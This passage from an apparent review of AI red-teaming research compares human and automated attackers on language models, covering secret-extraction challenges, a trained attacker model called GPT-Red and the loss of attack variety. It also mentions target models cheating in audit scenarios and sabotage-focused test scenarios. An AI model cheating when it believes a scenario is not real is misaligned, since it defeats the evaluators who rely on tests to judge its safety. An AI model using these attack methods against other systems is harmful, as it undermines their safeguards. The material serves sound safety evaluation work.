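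The codebase made the scenarios more realistic in the two combinations where it reduced cheating. The targets may have cheated less because the situation seemed real, or the auditor may have built a less tempting situation around the code. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Either way, a low score is weak evidence that a model is safe, because another auditor prompt might have produced a much higher one. Evaluators who want to find hazards should try several configurations and examine the worst results from each instead of averaging them.

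### People and programs on the same targets

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) is the largest direct comparison of human and automated red teaming. It covers 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users to solve 30 challenges, such as getting a language model to reveal a secret. Some users typed every message themselves, and others wrote programs to send messages.

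| | Manual | Automated |
|---|---|---|
| Users who solved the challenge they attempted | 47.6% | 69.5% |
| Average attempts per session | 8 | 473 |
| Median time to a solution | 1.5 minutes | 11.6 minutes |

Users who automated succeeded more often, but those who succeeded by hand were faster. The paper says about five times faster, though these medians give a ratio of nearly eight. Neither difference is a fair measure of the method, because users chose how to work. Those who could write a program were probably more skilled or persistent. They also had little reason to write one for a challenge they could solve by hand in two minutes, so the automated times come from harder problems. The automated group also includes users who combined both methods. Their success rate was 63.1%, compared with 76.9% for those who used only automation, but many who combined methods may have turned to automation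 after failing by hand.

Since then, programs have improved at the creative part of the work. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to attack other models while those models learned to resist. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) compared the model with people on scenarios from a 2025 red-teaming challenge. GPT-5.5, which had no such training, roughly matched the human participants when it had to produce a single attack without testing it first. GPT-Red, which could practise against its target, succeeded in far more scenarios than people did. Its training used as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest training runs of that kind, so few other evaluators could build an equivalent.

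Comparisons like this are hard to interpret. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) notes that open competitions attract many beginners, so the average participant may not be representative of experts. A program can also make thousands of attempts with the time and money a person needs for a few, so comparing them per attempt gives a different result from comparing them per hour or per dollar.

People who accept that programs outperform humans on volume often argue that humans are still needed to find new kinds of attack. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes manual red teaming as critical for this. The view has some support, because programs that learn from their successes tend to repeat them. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) reports on three runs in which an automated attacker adapted over 12 rounds. Its success rate remained above its starting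 level, but the variety of its attacks on any one behaviour fell by 37–39%. Part of this fall came from changes in the length of the attacks, and the experiment had no comparison group. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) also reports that successful attacks from an untrained model were slightly more varied than those from the best trained attackers. Rewarding variety sometimes helped, but it made training unstable.

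However, a program that becomes repetitive may still be as inventive as a person. People repeat themselves too, as the contractors did in the earlier experiment with violent stories. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red devised new and intricate strategies, and they trained it against many different models so that it wouldn't rely on one model's quirks.

None of these comparisons counted the different kinds of failure that people and programs found on the same targets, so the claim about novelty remains largely untested. Evaluators could test it by giving people and programs the same agent and budget, sorting the confirmed failures into kinds, and counting the kinds that only one side found. They should also record who chose what to look for. For example, people wrote Petri's standard scenarios to focus mostly on high-stakes sabotage, so an auditor that follows them may never create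 the situation that triggers a different hazard.
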